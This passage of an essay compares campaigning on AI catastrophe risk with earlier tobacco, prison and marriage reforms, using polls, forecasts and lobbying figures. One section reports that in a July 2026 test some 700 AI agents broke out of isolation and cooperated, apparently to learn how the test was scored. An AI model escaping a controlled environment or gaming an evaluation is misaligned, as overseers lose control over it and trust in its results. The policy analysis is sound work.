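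Vouching also keeps its value even if 49 people privately refused to help before one agreed. A Republican legislator who already worries about AI may stay silent because she fears that her voters will think her disloyal. She would look to Bannon's endorsement for evidence that someone her voters trust can take this position and keep their trust, rather than for evidence of how dangerous AI is. One good example may be enough, though public objections from people of equal standing can weaken it, as the evangelical campaigners for action on global warming discovered. Bannon is therefore more useful for reassuring Trump's supporters in Congress than for convincing the general public that the danger is real.

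## How AI catastrophe differs from the three reform campaigns

Steve Bannon can show a Republican legislator that someone her voters trust is worried about AI, but she could share his worry and still have no political protection if she voted for a particular bill. Bannon signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence, and later a letter asking that dangerous models require government approval. Curi reported that even administration officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

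### A wide range of demands

The marriage campaign asked for marriage licences for same-sex couples, and every New York senator in 2011 knew what a yes vote meant. Tobacco and prison reformers wanted several things but usually put them to legislators one at a time. AI proposals range from incident reports to prohibition, and someone who supports one may oppose another. Some advocates want an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But in a September 2026 poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do if it slowed its own development.

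This range of demands mainly weakens vouching, because a trusted conservative can certify a position only if people know what it is. Campaigners' best response is to divide AI policy into bounded reforms and vouch for each in turn. One law could make companies report serious incidents. Others could require outside audits, tests before release or a way to shut a system down in an emergency. Congress could pass any of these without the rest and revise it later. A modest law can also prepare the way for a stronger one. The requirement to publish an annual report on smoking, for example, gave Koop his evidence and his reason to speak.

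Laws requiring incident reports, audits and off switches may not prevent an AI catastrophe. An incident report comes after the event. Auditors can miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for, and testing is itself risky. The Hugging Face breach began during a test. An off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. People who think only prohibition is safe can reasonably fear that Congress would pass an audit law and then do nothing more. But nothing suggests that a prohibition could pass soon, and reports and audits would at least produce facts that might win votes for a stronger law.

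### Acting alone and correcting mistakes

States can pass some AI laws on their own, just as Massachusetts could marry same-sex couples in 2004 without any other state's agreement and Texas could change its probation system while its neighbours waited to see what happened. Colorado, California and New York have each passed an AI law. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of the Colorado and California laws, won House seats in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). However, Trump issued an executive order in 2025 that tried to bar states from regulating AI, as Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) recounts. Still, few companies build the most advanced models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a California AI law, unlike the state's marriage law, can affect users everywhere.

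A prohibition is harder for one government to achieve, because companies elsewhere can carry on. How much this matters depends on whether the work moves to those companies. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a law makes four of the companies completely safe, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. But if the four companies' staff and investors move to the fifth, and its risk rises to 5% a year, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the law has not reduced the risk.

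Vouching is little use here, because Bannon has no standing with officials in Beijing. An unlikely ally in high office could do more. For example, a president with a record of hostility to China could play Nixon's part and sign an agreement with its government. American opinion might allow it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing, so such a president would have to persuade his own party first.

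The earlier reformers could also tell a nervous legislator that the state could later repeal the change, as Louisiana did with much of its 2017 sentencing reform. Congress could repeal an AI law too, though American companies might by then have lost ground to foreign ones. The fact that a catastrophe could not be undone is a good argument for acting early, but only with someone who already thinks the danger is real.

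### Forecasts instead of counts

Koop could report that smoking caused 30% of cancer deaths, and Texas officials could count their prisoners. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Even if a law prevented one, its supporters would have no visible result to point to, whereas supporters of the Texas reforms could point to a closed prison.

The lack of evidence makes a surprising endorsement less informative. The opponent in the earlier example raised a listener's belief from 30% to about 81% because she would rarely endorse a false claim, which assumes she can tell which claims are false. A conservative broadcaster has little way of knowing whether future AI systems will escape human control. If his probability of endorsing the warning is 0.20 when it is true and 0.15 when it is false, his endorsement raises a listener's belief from 30% to only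 (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.15), or about 36%.

Governments sometimes act on forecasts. Texas passed its 2007 reforms because analysts predicted a shortage of prison beds. But those analysts were working from figures the state had collected for years, and people who forecast an AI catastrophe have no comparable data. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity.

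The incidents of that summer narrowed the difference between AI catastrophe and the three campaigns. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

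The breach is a documented example of three things people could previously dismiss as speculation: AI agents exceeding their instructions, breaking out of a controlled environment, and cooperating to do so. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because it killed nobody and people regained control. It does not show that a more capable system would resist being shut down, or how likely mass death is. As evidence, it is closer to the early laboratory findings on tobacco than to the surgeon general's report.

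The public seems to make a similar distinction. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026 found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

### Nobody has met a victim

Some unlikely allies in the earlier campaigns knew people the issue affected. Rob Portman had a gay son, and Prison Fellowship's volunteers met prisoners every week. Nobody has lost a relative to an AI catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and his example of machines turning on people was the film *Terminator*.

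Familiarity with AI may even work against the campaign. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The difference remained after allowing for age, education, party and other characteristics. This may be because people who dislike AI avoid it, rather than because using it makes people more hopeful. But the survey provides no evidence that using chatbots daily makes people fear them.

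Opposition to building a data centre nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while views of AI in general hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were about as opposed to a nearby data centre as everyone else. It is easier to campaign against a building that may raise people's electricity bills than against a catastrophe that has only been forecast.

The lack of victims weakens conversion stories, which usually depend on a relationship or an event. Campaigners can still use speakers who were not harmed themselves. In the canvassing experiments, volunteers who were not transgender did as well as those who were. An engineer who left an AI company because of what he saw there also has a conversion story. Campaigners can also tell stories about people whom existing AI systems have hurt, but these may win support for a different law. A mother whose child came to harm after using a chatbot has a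 strong reason to want rules about children and chatbots, but no particular reason to want inspections of AI laboratories.

### How long the campaigns took

The time available for an AI campaign could be much shorter than reformers have usually needed, or about the same:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon general's report on smoking, 1964 | Federal regulation of tobacco products, 2009 | 45 years |
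| Founding of Prison Fellowship, 1976 | First Step Act, 2018 | 42 years |
| Hawaii's court ruling on marriage, 1993 | Marriage in every state, 2015 | 22 years |
| Launch of Right on Crime, 2010 | First Step Act, 2018 | 8 years |
| Proposition 8, 2008 | Marriage in every state, 2015 | just under 7 years |
| Perry's veto of probation reform, 2005 | Texas reforms, 2007 | 2 years |
| Reagan's request for an AIDS report, February 1986 | Koop's report, October 1986 | 8 months |

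The seven years after Proposition 8 are a misleading model of how quickly reform can happen because couples had been suing for the right to marry since the early 1970s. All the short intervals in the table followed years of preparation.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one of the faster forecasts of 2026. In May, The Decoder reported that he gave a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. That would leave campaigners about two years. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a much slower forecast. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. The survey used a demanding definition, under which a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date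 would leave campaigners 24 years, slightly longer than the marriage campaign took after Hawaii. However, the institute said that recent test results suggested its experts were substantially underestimating progress.

Both are forecasts of milestones, not of catastrophe, which might come earlier, later or never. But campaigners would need different allies depending on which forecast is right. If Clark is right, they don't have time for anything like Colson's thirty years of friendships and prison visits, and should concentrate on people who already hold office or have evidence. A law can move quickly when someone has already prepared it and an event makes it urgent.

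If the slower forecast is right, patient vouching becomes worthwhile again, and the danger is impatience. A conservative who tells his friends that disaster will come by 2028 will have little credibility in 2030 if it has not. He would do better to argue that the date is uncertain and the precautions are worth taking either way. That argument is less dramatic, but it would still be credible after a few uneventful years.

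### Party positions are less settled

Republican legislators who supported same-sex marriage in 2011 were defying most of their own voters. On AI regulation they would usually be agreeing with them. In February and March 2026, majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The table compares that survey with the centre's summer survey and the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll:

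| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (February–March) | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI (October) | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| AI is bad for society (October) | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (October) | 40% | 34% | 24% |

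The AP-NORC poll also found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

An ally who agrees with most of her party's voters is less surprising, so her endorsement persuades the public less. She is also easier to recruit and risks less when she votes with the campaign. Weak party positions therefore make source cues less valuable but votes easier to win. Even candidates the industry backs may be open to persuasion. Leading the Future, an election-spending group that wants light regulation, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship in November 2026. He then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

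But Republican voters may not punish a politician for ignoring their views. In the October poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, as did 49% of other Republicans. MAGA supporters made up about six in ten Republicans, so about 68% of the party approved. Yet 54% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions. Many of these people presumably like the president more than they dislike his policy, and they are the voters Bannon is best placed to reach.

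The parties are also closer on AI than on other subjects, though still far apart. In the first Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey, but the question measured opinions of Harris and Trump at least as much as opinions of AI.

Republican allies may soon be harder to recruit. In the 2026 elections many Democrats campaigned against technology companies, whose best-known investors gave mainly to Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Congress who took the result as a mandate to go after the industry. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, fewer Republicans will support it, though those who do will be more surprising allies. About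 half of Americans said in the October poll that they trusted neither party on AI, so the sides are not yet fixed, and campaigners who want Republican votes have a reason to ask for them now.

### The industry's money

AI companies have put more money into elections than cigarette makers had in the 1990s, but they are funding both sides. The table compares AI spending with what the tobacco industry spent fighting over a Senate bill in 1998. The tobacco figures come from Public Citizen's *Big Tobacco Lobbying Costs $81,000 Per Member of Congress* (1998). The AI figures come from NDTV Profit, Infobae, Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

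| | Tobacco, 1998 | AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | $43.3 million in six months, by six companies and three trade groups | Almost $130 million in 2025, by all clients on AI issues; $5.8 million by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in July–September 2026 |
| Lobbyists | 192 | More than 3,500 who worked on AI at least once in 2025 |
| Elections | $5.6 million in contributions, 77% of it to Republicans | At least $54 million by Leading the Future for light regulation; more than $63 million by Public First for stricter rules |

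Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the tobacco figures should be doubled for a fair comparison. The AI lobbying totals include hospitals, banks and many others that may not object to safety rules, and software and services companies employed only 30% of the lobbyists. The three AI companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million, but the watchdog that compiled them announced a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. At their peak, the cigarette makers spent far more on lobbying than these three companies do. Election spending has grown much more, partly because groups like Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, did not exist in 1998.

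Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's network had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). That makes it hard to accept Brendan Steinhauser's complaint, quoted by Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The results don't show which side spent better. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many had safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 won. In the Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

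Money can protect a Republican ally from attack advertisements, but Roy McDonald still lost his primary after voting for same-sex marriage in New York. Republican primary voters are more likely to agree with an ally on AI than they were on marriage.

It is harder to tell whether AI investors have become a core Republican constituency, like the energy companies in the dispute over creation care, or one the party can offend without losing much, like the prison guards who opposed prison reform. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of the largest investors in AI, gave $116 million to the 2026 campaigns, mainly to Republicans. The heads of AI companies also have better access to politicians than the cigarette makers had. The cigarette makers hired a former Senate majority leader and a former Republican Party chairman as lobbyists, while six AI and technology companies signed an accord with Trump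 himself.

AI investors have so much money and access that they look more like the energy companies than the prison guards. But donors cast few votes, while populists and social conservatives cast many and include some of the industry's loudest critics. The condition is therefore only half met. Many Republican voters will be receptive to an ally who vouches for regulation, but an ally who seeks votes for it in Congress will meet well-funded opposition.

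That opposition has the easier task because it needs to stop a bill only once. In 1998 the Republican senator John McCain sponsored a bill to give the Food and Drug Administration some power over nicotine. It grew out of a settlement in which cigarette makers would have accepted new rules in return for protection from lawsuits. The industry turned against the bill after senators removed that protection. AI companies that now offer to accept federal rules if Congress overrides state laws might also turn against a bill if it lost the override.

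The cigarette makers spent $40 million on a three-month campaign against McCain's bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smiles in a Smoky Room* (1998). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Contributed $32 Million Since 1995 to Thwart Public Health Policy* records that 57 senators voted to end debate on 17 June, three fewer than the bill needed. The states won their settlement later that year without Congress, but the Food and Drug Administration did not get authority over tobacco for another eleven years. On Clark's forecast, an eleven-year delay would be far too long for AI.
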